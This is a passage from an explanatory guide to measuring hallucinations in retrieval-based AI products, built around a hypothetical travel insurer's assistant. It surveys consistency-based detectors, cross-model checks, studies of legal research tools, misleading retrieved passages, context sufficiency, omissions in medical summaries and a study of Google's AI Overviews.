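For a product that handles only text, the scores are a poor guide. Errors in reading pictures, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. The models also worked without web search or documents. The insurer can still use the scoring rule on its own questions, and it can run each question more times than the rule requires. If the assistant is correct on five of six runs, the chance that four of those six runs, drawn at random, are all correct is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. Averaging that chance over all the questions gives a steadier estimate than using only the first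 four runs.

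## Using disagreement between answers to find errors

The hypothetical travel insurer could tell which of the assistant's 20 replies were wrong because it knew the right answer to its question about stolen luggage. Most customer questions have no reference answer, but disagreement between repeated answers may still expose an error. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned but give a different answer each time it invents one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all of them wrong.

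Comparing answers to find errors works only if disagreement usually means that an answer is wrong and agreement usually means that it is right. The second assumption is weaker, because models also repeat wrong answers.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built an early detector of this kind for long answers. The model answers the question once for the user and then several more times. A grader compares each sentence of the first answer with each of the extra ones. Of the five ways of comparing that the researchers tried, the best was to ask a language model whether the extra answer supports the sentence. The score is

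inconsistency = extra answers that do not support the sentence ÷ all extra answers.

Suppose the assistant tells a customer "We pay within five working days", and 15 of 20 extra answers do not support this. The sentence scores 0.75, which suggests the model made it up.

In the original test of SelfCheckGPT, GPT-3 wrote Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Using 20 extra passages per subject, SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4 out of 100 at finding the false sentences, compared with 87.5 for the best method based on GPT-3's own word probabilities. The score is the share of flagged sentences that were flagged correctly, averaged over all sensitivity settings. Random flagging would have scored 73, because 73% of the sentences were false. SelfCheckGPT scored 67 at finding the true sentences, compared with 27 for random flagging.

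Replacing the extra passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score for detecting false sentences only slightly, from 93.4 to 93.6. That is encouraging for anyone without a reference text, though one paragraph leaves out much of what a passage might mention. The score of 93.4 would be much lower for a product in which only 4% of sentences are false.

### Semantic entropy

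Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure how widely the meanings of the answers vary. The model answers the same question ten times. A grader puts two answers in one group if each entails the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is

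*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

summed over all the groups. (Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and performs about as well.)

The 20 answers about stolen luggage formed groups of 14, 4 and 2, so

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80.

If all 20 answers had differed, *H* would be ln 20, or 3.00. If all 20 had been "48 hours", *H* would be 0, the same as for 20 correct answers.

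Those 20 answers came from five wordings of the question, whereas Farquhar and colleagues repeat a single wording. Their method would have done badly here if applied to one wording at a time. The Spanish wording got "48 hours" four times, so its entropy is 0 even though every answer was wrong. The wording with typing errors got two right answers and two abstentions, which gives an entropy of 0.69 even though no answer was wrong.

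The original test covered six open-weight models and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic. Farquhar and colleagues report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every difference in wording as a difference in meaning, and 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true.

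The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of these questions because models given the passages made too few errors to study. Their result is therefore weak evidence about RAG products, which always supply passages.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of one person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Measuring disagreement among the answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

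### SAC3

A model can also consistently get a question wrong in one wording but get it right in another. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 "Is 3691 a prime number?", and the model said no every time and gave false factors. When asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", it correctly said yes.

Their method therefore compares the original answer with answers to ten rewordings of the question, and with a second model's answers to all of them. A language model writes the rewordings and checks that each keeps the meaning. The grader compares question-answer pairs, since "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The score for the rewordings is the share of their answers that disagree with the original answer.

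This would catch the assistant's error in Spanish. All 16 answers to the other four wordings disagree with "48 hours", so that answer scores 1. The correct "24 hours" from the first rewording scores 0.38 because six of the 16 answers to the other wordings disagree with it.

With GPT-3.5, rewording 500 questions about prime numbers raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every number in the test was prime and the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves. A model that answered yes to every rewording would have got a perfect score, even if it couldn't tell whether a number was prime.

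Two sets of 250 open questions, which used answers from GPT-3.5 itself, are more informative. On one, the AUROC was 0.74 with repeated questions, 0.81 with reworded questions and 0.88 with the best second model. On the other, rewording raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.77, and adding the second model did not help.

### Wrong answers that repeat

The main objection to all these methods is that they miss stable errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as stable if the model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers were all wrong and meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made about as many stable errors as smaller models, or slightly more. They made far fewer errors that varied between samples, so stable errors made up a larger share of their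 total.

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives 40 wrong answers per 1,000, of which 10 are stable and 30 vary. A disagreement check catches 24 of the varying errors, or 60% of all errors. A stronger model then cuts the varying errors to 10 but leaves the 10 stable ones. If the check still catches 80% of the varying errors, it now catches eight of 20 errors, or 40%.

In tests by Tan and colleagues, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between repeated answers and 0.36 to 0.54 on stable errors, which stayed the same. The low scores matter less than how common stable errors are, because the scores follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy. A stable error has an entropy of about zero, and no right answer can have less.

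The training that turns a raw model into an assistant may be part of the cause. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that all ten of the raw Qwen3-14B's answers had the same meaning on 1% of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 28.5% for the tuned version. The effect was much smaller in some other model families and nearly absent with one training recipe. When all ten answers agree, they may be right or wrong, and comparing them can't show which.

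Stable errors also occur in stronger models. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 write programs repeatedly. The programs all behaved in the same wrong way on 3% of the tasks in one benchmark, over 10% in another and 32% in a third. In one task, a function had to return the largest value in a mixed list of integers, decimals and text. Claude's programs always returned the largest number, but the hidden tests expected the largest integer.

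When the researchers made the task descriptions vague or contradictory, the rate rose to over 50% on some versions of one benchmark. The models often settled on one reading of a vague request instead of giving varied answers. If a customer asks how much the insurer pays for a late suitcase without naming a policy, its assistant might give the standard limit every time. The entropy would then be zero, even though the answer is wrong for premium customers.

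Long answers have a related problem, because once a false statement is in the text, the model continues from it and the continuation varies less. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers by four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones overall, and about twice as many in the largest model.

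### How many errors rewording recovers

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, measured how many wrong answers persist when the question is reworded. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in about ten wordings, and varied the instructions and the randomness of the output. Of the questions that a model first got wrong, it answered 62% correctly under at least one condition, expressed uncertainty at least once on another 2%, and did neither on the remaining 36%.

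The 36% is an upper limit on errors that stay the same however the question is worded, because it includes questions that got several different wrong answers. Kim and colleagues call the 36% "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use that word for almost the opposite, answers that change arbitrarily between runs, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

The 62% is less encouraging than it looks, because across 30 wordings the typical question in this group got a right answer only 13% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. Rewording the question would reveal that something was wrong, but the most common answer could still be wrong.

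When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", the share of questions with only confident wrong answers fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with no right answer but some expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The insurer could try this cheap change before paying for repeated sampling. However, one expression of uncertainty was enough to move a question out of the confident group, so customers who worded the question differently could still get a confident wrong answer. The detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the confident errors that remained.

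### Asking a second model

A second model often does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a stable error, though it may have made different errors on the rest. Disagreement between the two models shows that at least one is wrong, but someone still has to find out which.

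Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) show in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that checking a model's answers against those of other models need not require more samples. They compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models of similar size. The mixed set detected errors better on average on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15 in AUROC, on questions that require combining several facts. In a separate test on SimpleQA, adding other models' answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is little better than guessing.

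The second model can also read the answer instead of writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the second model's internal activations as it processed the answer. In one test on stable errors, a detector that used only Llama 3.1 70B's activations had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a detector that used the answering model's own activations. An insurer that buys access to a closed model could therefore check that model's answers with an open-weight model, though it would need labelled answers to train the detector.

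Comparing answers doesn't help much when the error comes from the documents. If the search retrieves last year's booklet, a second model that reads the same passage will also answer "48 hours". The evidence that a second model helps comes mainly from questions that models answer from memory, where models from different companies can make different mistakes because their training data differs.

### Changing the question so that the answer must change

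Software testers use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) applies these rules to language models. The simplest rule is that a reworded question should get the same answer, and others are that the answer should change.

If the assistant says that a 14-hour luggage delay is covered, for example, it should also say that a 20-hour delay is covered. If it says the 20-hour delay isn't covered, at least one of the answers is wrong. This check needs no reference answer, and it works even if the assistant gives the same two answers every time. But an assistant that applied a 10-hour limit instead of the correct 12 would pass, because it would say yes to both questions, and it would wrongly tell customers whose luggage was 11 hours late that they were covered.

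The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes uses of this method in products that work from data or documents. One tool, MRSQLGen, tests models that turn questions into database queries. It can check whether one result is a subset of another. For example, the claims the insurer paid in June should be a subset of those it paid all year. Another tool, MetaRAG, creates variants and checks them against the retrieved context, so it tests faithfulness more than truth.

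*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) presents a tool that automates such tests and applies 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all now old models. It is less clear how many real faults the tests find, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists the method's true positive rate as an open question.

### False alarms

Disagreement does not prove that an answer is wrong, as *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) points out. Some questions have several right answers. If a customer asks how to prove that a camera was in a stolen suitcase, the assistant might suggest a receipt in one reply and a photograph in another. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was least useful for summaries, because one article can have many good summaries.

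Answers can also differ only in detail. In the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The grader put these in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer. Randomness in sampling can cause the same problem. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT's first answer, at temperature zero, was right, but several of the more random samples were wrong.

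A RAG product may also retrieve different passages for each sample. Two replies may then differ even though both are correct, because one gives the payment limit for a standard policy and the other gives the limit for a premium policy. The insurer can avoid this by retrieving once and reusing the passages for every sample, but the check will then miss errors that a different search would have exposed.

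Because most answers are right, such false alarms can easily outnumber the errors found, as they did with the insurer's grader.

### The cost of repeated answers

Checking an eight-sentence reply with SelfCheckGPT takes 20 extra replies and 160 comparisons (eight sentences is about the average length in the SelfCheckGPT test). Using four extra replies cuts this to 32 comparisons, and in the original test it lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76. Semantic entropy with ten short answers needs 18 entailment checks if the answers all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. SAC3 makes three times as many calls as repeating the question, plus the calls needed to write the rewordings and compare the answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four rewordings are enough.

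Simpler comparisons take less computation, but they still need the extra answers. SelfCheckGPT's word-counting version, which looks for words that rarely appear in the other samples, scored 85.6 at finding false sentences, compared with 93.4 for the language-model version. *SelfCheck-Eval* extends word counting to include words with similar meanings.

Another option is to stop sampling at the first disagreement, as Richter and Papadakis do. This saves few samples in a product that usually repeats its answer, because sampling then continues to the limit. It also takes many identical answers to show that a different one is unlikely. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the insurer needs 29 of them to be 95% confident that the chance of a different answer is below 10%. With ten, it can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 26%. Identical answers can also all be wrong,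 however many there are.

The method that takes the least computation needs no extra answers. Many providers report the probabilities of the words a model generates, and Liu uses these to calculate how uncertain the model was at each word. On school mathematics, this uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 0.72, and answering only the half of the questions with the lowest uncertainty raised accuracy from 84% to 93%. On questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC was only 0.52. Detectors that use a model's internal activations have done better, but providers of closed models do not give access to those activations.

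*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows" alongside other safeguards. The check is practical for some live questions. If the insurer receives 10,000 questions a day, generating ten extra answers to each would add 100,000 answers. Checking only the 2% about medical emergencies would add 2,000, or 20% more than it generates now. The product can generate the extra answers at the same time, but the customer has to wait while it compares them if the check is to stop a wrong answer. For common questions, the insurer can run the check overnight and have a claims handler review the answers that disagree. The handler should also review some that agree, since the check cannot find errors that the model repeats in every answer.

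## Errors that a faithfulness score misses

An assistant that answers from last year's policy booklet will give the same wrong deadline every time. A faithfulness check will not catch the error, because the booklet supports the answer, and neither will comparing repeated answers, because they all match.

The invented travel insurer can measure how often this happens by grading the same answers for both support and truth. Suppose it grades 1,000 answers, each containing one claim, and the graders make no mistakes.

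| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the retrieved text** | 860 | 60 | 920 |
| **Unsupported** | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| **Total** | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Of the 1,000 answers, 92% are faithful and 91% are true, but the faithfulness check flags only 30 of the 90 false answers, and 50 of its 80 flags fall on true ones. The grader already judges faithfulness perfectly, so a better one would not correct these errors. Because the two percentages are so close, a manager might mistakenly use one in place of the other.

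The flags do help the insurer decide which answers to review first, because 38% of the unsupported answers are false, compared with 6.5% of the supported ones. They work less well as a filter, because if the insurer withheld every flagged answer, customers would still receive 60 false answers and would miss 50 true ones.

### Legal research tools

Legal research is a hard test for RAG products, because a real court decision may concern a different rule, apply only in another state or no longer be good law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three products that answer from legal databases: Lexis+ AI, made by LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both made by Thomson Reuters. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick them to suit the results, and graded every response by hand.

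Magesh and colleagues call a response correct if its facts are right and it addresses at least part of the question. A correct response is grounded if its key statements cite legal documents that support them and apply to the question, misgrounded if a cited document fails either condition, and ungrounded if key statements have no citation. They count any incorrect or misgrounded response as a hallucination. This test is stricter than faithfulness because a response that accurately reports a decision from the wrong state is faithful to its context but still counts as a hallucination.

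| Product | Correct and grounded | Incomplete (refused or ungrounded) | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete responses, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and roughly 45% for each of the other two tools. GPT-4, which answered without retrieving documents, hallucinated on 43% of all the questions, according to a chart in *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in the online legal journal LLRX.

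The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could work out likely causes of the hallucinations. The table shows how many of each product's hallucinations each cause contributed to. Some hallucinations had more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
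| The model made a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's search failed, for example, when it was asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. It relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated idea with a similar name. In another response, it misapplied a source by answering a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule with a decision about deadlines in the tax court.

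It also gave outdated law, answering a question about abortion with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The decision it cited is real and still stands, but describes the overruled standard. A faithfulness grader could pass all three answers.

A faithfulness score should catch many of the reasoning errors. For example, Westlaw's product wrote that a court had recognized players' rights in content they made for the game Second Life, but the retrieved passage only described an announcement by the defendant. Reasoning errors were more common in Westlaw's hallucinations than in those of Lexis+ AI, so a faithfulness score would probably catch a larger share of Westlaw's and exaggerate the difference between the products. However, the percentages for Lexis+ AI are based on only about 35 hallucinated responses.

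The vendors had used narrower meanings of "hallucination". LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which was true only in that the links led to real documents. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's product "to nearly zero", apparently counting only invented cases, statutes and regulations. Two months earlier, another executive at the company had defined hallucinations as plausible but completely false responses.

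Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, and noticed the products' responses changing during that time. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the flaws appear to come from older versions. The researchers also chose hard questions on purpose, because they wanted to test the claim that RAG had solved the problem of hallucination rather than estimate an everyday error rate. A firm choosing a product now can reuse their definitions and method, but should not rely on the percentages.

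### False and conflicting passages

A false passage can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often this happens with 100 questions from a test of common misconceptions. Without any passages, GPT-4o got 74 right and Llama 3.1 8B got 49. Both models then answered again with three passages in the prompt. Each passage was either taken from Wikipedia or written by Llama, in an encyclopedia's tone, to contradict the right answer. The instructions told the models to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

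Yigit-Sert's measure is the parametric override rate, named after the model's parameters:

questions right from memory but wrong with passages ÷ questions right from memory.

| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One of three | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two of three | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| All three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Surprisingly, even the Wikipedia passages in the top row displaced more than a third of the right answers. Yigit-Sert suggests that automatic retrieval left some noise or incomplete evidence in these passages. For GPT-4o, three Wikipedia passages displaced 28 of the 74 right answers and three false passages displaced 42, so the falsehood of the passages accounts for only 14 more wrong answers.

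That comparison understates the harm, because GPT-4o's wrong answers were also more assertive with false passages. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and the average was 1.61 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. Since the maximum is 2, the average with Wikipedia passages was at most 0.39. At most 11 of those 28 wrong answers were therefore unhedged, compared with at least 34 of the 42 with false passages. As a share of the 74 questions, unhedged wrong answers rose from at most 15% to at least 46%.

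A faithfulness score would reward a model for repeating errors in the passages it is given. When asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model answered 86 billion from memory but 97 billion after reading false passages. The passages support 97 billion, so the false answer passes. If the model had kept to 86 billion, the grader would have flagged it as unsupported.

When two passages give different figures, a grader that looks for any supporting passage will accept either one. The insurer can help the model choose between them by labeling each passage with its booklet's year when the software splits the booklets.

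Telling the model to abstain only partly helps. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on the same questions with four kinds of context: good passages, weaker passages, passages that lacked the answer, and irrelevant passages with one fluent but misleading passage among them. According to the summary in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

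Yigit-Sert's experiment used only 100 questions and two models that are now old, and its false passages were artificial. The risk may also be greater for the insurer. The models in the test had learned the right answers and sometimes gave them despite the false passages, but a model that was never given the insurer's rules cannot correct an outdated booklet from what it has learned.

### Passages that do not settle the question

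A passage can be true, current and on topic without containing enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

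Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant how much the insurer pays for a late suitcase, and the search returns only a passage giving the limit for standard policies, 300 euros. If the assistant answers "We pay up to 300 euros", a faithfulness grader passes the answer because it repeats the passage accurately. But the limit under a premium policy is 600 euros, and the customer has not named a policy, so the assistant should have asked which one they have.

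A grader can judge whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question before the model writes anything. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases that Joren and colleagues had chosen to be difficult. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 87% to 96%. Searching the passages for the correct answer was right 81% of the time, but a company can do that only when it already knows the answer.

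A sufficient context can still contain a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues allow this deliberately, because their check has to work on live questions whose answers nobody knows. Last year's booklet counts as sufficient for a question about the police deadline, even if the deadline has since changed.

Joren and colleagues found that the strongest models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered well when the context was sufficient but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not. Leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time with insufficient context, so a product that declined all these questions would lose those correct answers. They therefore used both the sufficiency check and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer, which raised the share of answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

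Irrelevant or incomplete passages can also lead a model to answer when it would otherwise have declined. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites an earlier result in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. It also tested 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, which were instructed to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions with insufficient context, and refused up to 29.7% of another 300 with sufficient context.

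A context can also be sufficient for only part of a question. A customer may ask how soon to report a theft and whether the insurer will pay for a new passport, when the retrieved passages cover only the deadline. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* studies questions where the model should answer one part and abstain on the other. Earlier tests gave each question a single score, which cannot show that the assistant handled one part well and the other badly, so the insurer should grade the parts separately.

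### Facts that the answer leaves out

Leaving out a fact adds no unsupported claim, so it cannot lower a faithfulness score, but it can reverse the meaning of an answer. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorized sleeping and camping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*, which discusses the law. It did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck down the law in that decision.

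Omission is a common fault in medical summaries. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a surgical team tried an AI assistant on 62 patients' charts in September 2025. Of the summaries, 84% scored 4 or 5 for accuracy and 85% scored 4 or 5 for citing their sources. But 45% got a negative score for thoroughness because they left out pertinent information.

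Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined summaries of 100 emergency visits written by GPT-4, now a very old model. They found inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42%, and omissions of relevant information in 47%. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale up to 7.

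*Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (Yesil Science, 2026) describes a larger study, which Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted on the medical preprint site medRxiv in August 2026. They examined a tool built into the electronic records of a seven-hospital system. The tool wrote 706 summaries of 445 hospital encounters. A detection program split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary.

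Some of the statements that Yesil Science calls fabricated may have been flagged by mistake. The researchers compared the finished program's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on only five summaries, and the two agreed on 286 of 295 statements. If all nine disagreements were false alarms, and false alarms were as common in the other summaries, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong.

The tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. A summary could be fully faithful to those notes and still omit an allergy recorded in one of the others. The 5.8% figure does not show how often such omissions happened, because hospital notes repeat a lot of information and the tool may have skipped mostly duplicates. To find out, physicians would have to list the important facts in a sample of full records and count how many appear in the summaries.

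The summaries were also inconsistent. When the tool wrote a summary a second time, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two doctors could therefore read different accounts of the same patient. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking.

### Citations added to an answer from memory

A product may generate an answer from what its model learned in training and attach a source afterwards. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's product added its citations in a second step and left out cases that Westlaw's database marks as bad law. Statements from overruled cases then appeared without a citation, so readers could not easily check the claims most likely to be false.

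An answer can get a perfect faithfulness score even if the model did not use the attached source, as long as the two happen to agree. Such an answer may stay the same when the source changes. The insurer can test for this by changing the police deadline from 24 to 36 hours in a copy of its documents. An assistant that still replies "24 hours" is not answering from the passage, and may have learned the deadline from the insurer's public website.

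The source attached to an answer often does not fully support it. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the AI company Oumi studied this in Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. Oumi searched Google for questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA and saved each overview with the passages it linked to. GPT-5 graded whether the overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own detector checked every claim against the linked passages. The results for overviews written by Gemini 3 cover 1,609 questions.

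| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

These categories differ from those in the insurer's table of 1,000 answers. "Correct" covers only the fact the question asked for, while "supported" covers every claim in the overview, about three on average. An overview in the middle row may have good support for its main answer but none for a side detail, which may be true or false.

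Even so, the results show that support and truth can be only weakly related. By Webb's figures, the linked passages supported about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94% on the 158 questions that Oumi could compare, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* reports that accuracy on the larger sets of questions rose from 85% in October to 91% in February.

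News reports confused the denominators. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 37% of Gemini 2's correct answers and 56% of Gemini 3's lacked full support. In Webb's account, those are percentages of all 158 overviews. The percentages of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and contains wrong reference answers. The spokesperson preferred SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version by Google's researchers. Webb answers that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. This suggests that the wrong reference answers have little effect on the scores, but it does not show that the questions resemble what people search for.

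In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, the *New York Times* estimates that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles over five trillion searches a year, so a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. The *Times* therefore seems to have assumed that every search produces an overview and that everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions.

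Oumi's measure of support may count some faithful claims as unsupported. It used only overviews whose links all pointed to particular passages, and checked the claims against those passages. Google's model may have used other parts of each page, or pages that the overview does not list. A claim based on that text would be faithful to the model's sources, but a reader who followed the link to the marked passage would not find support for it there.

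### What to measure beside faithfulness

To catch these errors, the insurer has to test what the search finds, which sources it draws on and what the answer omits. The list of required facts that the insurer used to grade long answers also works for the search:

retrieval recall = required facts in the retrieved passages ÷ required facts.

The share of those facts that reach the answer is its completeness.

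The insurer's list for a stolen suitcase has five facts. Suppose the retrieved passages contain four of them and the answer accurately gives three of those four. Faithfulness is then 100%, retrieval recall is 80% and completeness is 60%. The insurer has two faults to fix, because the search missed one fact and the model left out another.

Do Rosario and colleagues sorted failures in a similar way when they compared three RAG products. For each failure, they recorded whether the retrieved text lacked the answer, the product didn't use an answer that was in the text, or the graders had marked a good answer wrong. In a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product in pilot runs, the product declined to answer even though the retrieved text contained the answer, so a better search would not have prevented them.

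Relevance needs checking in two places. Answer relevance shows whether the reply addresses the customer's question, but a passage can also be about the right subject and the wrong policy. The insurer can store a policy name, a start date and an end date with every passage, and then calculate

source quality = retrieved passages in force for this customer's policy ÷ retrieved passages.

A program can do this for every live answer without a grader, and can remove expired passages before they reach the model. The program needs the customer's policy and the date of the loss, since a theft last December may fall under last year's rules.

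A page's date is a poor guide to its quality on the open web, and a product also has to judge who wrote the page. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common of the 5,380 sources in Oumi's study, according to The Decoder. An overview that accurately repeats a mistaken Facebook post counts as fully supported. Facebook appeared in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, a difference too small to justify rejecting an answer because it cites Facebook.

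| Error | Measure that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The search retrieves the wrong passage | retrieval recall |
| The passage is out of date or for another policy | source quality |
| Passages conflict | source quality, or a check for contradictions |
| The passages do not settle the question | context sufficiency |
| The answer leaves out a required fact | completeness |
| The answer avoids the question | answer relevance |
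| The answer comes from memory | changing the passage and asking again |

An answer that repeats a misprint in the current booklet would pass every check in the table. To find the error, a claims handler has to compare a sample of answers with the rules the insurer actually applies.

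## Setting limits, monitoring a live product and publishing a rate

Suppose the invented travel insurer's assistant gives 50,000 answers a month, and a developer proposes an update that makes fewer mistakes.

| | Current version | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,000 (2%) | 500 (1%) |
| Serious errors, share of wrong answers | 5% | 20% |
| Serious errors | 50 | 100 |

The update halves the hallucination rate but doubles the number of customers who get a seriously wrong answer. An insurer that looked only at the rate would release the update.

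### Severity classes and separate limits

The insurer first has to define "serious". Definitions based on consequences work best, because two claims handlers will agree more easily on whether an error could make a customer lose a payout than on whether it is "major".

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | could cost the customer a payout or endanger their health | a police deadline of 48 hours instead of 24 |
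| Moderate | costs the customer time or a small sum | the wrong postal address for receipts |
| Minor | unlikely to change what the customer does | the wrong payment time |

One way to use these classes is to count each serious error as *w* ordinary ones:

weighted errors = ordinary errors + *w* × serious errors.

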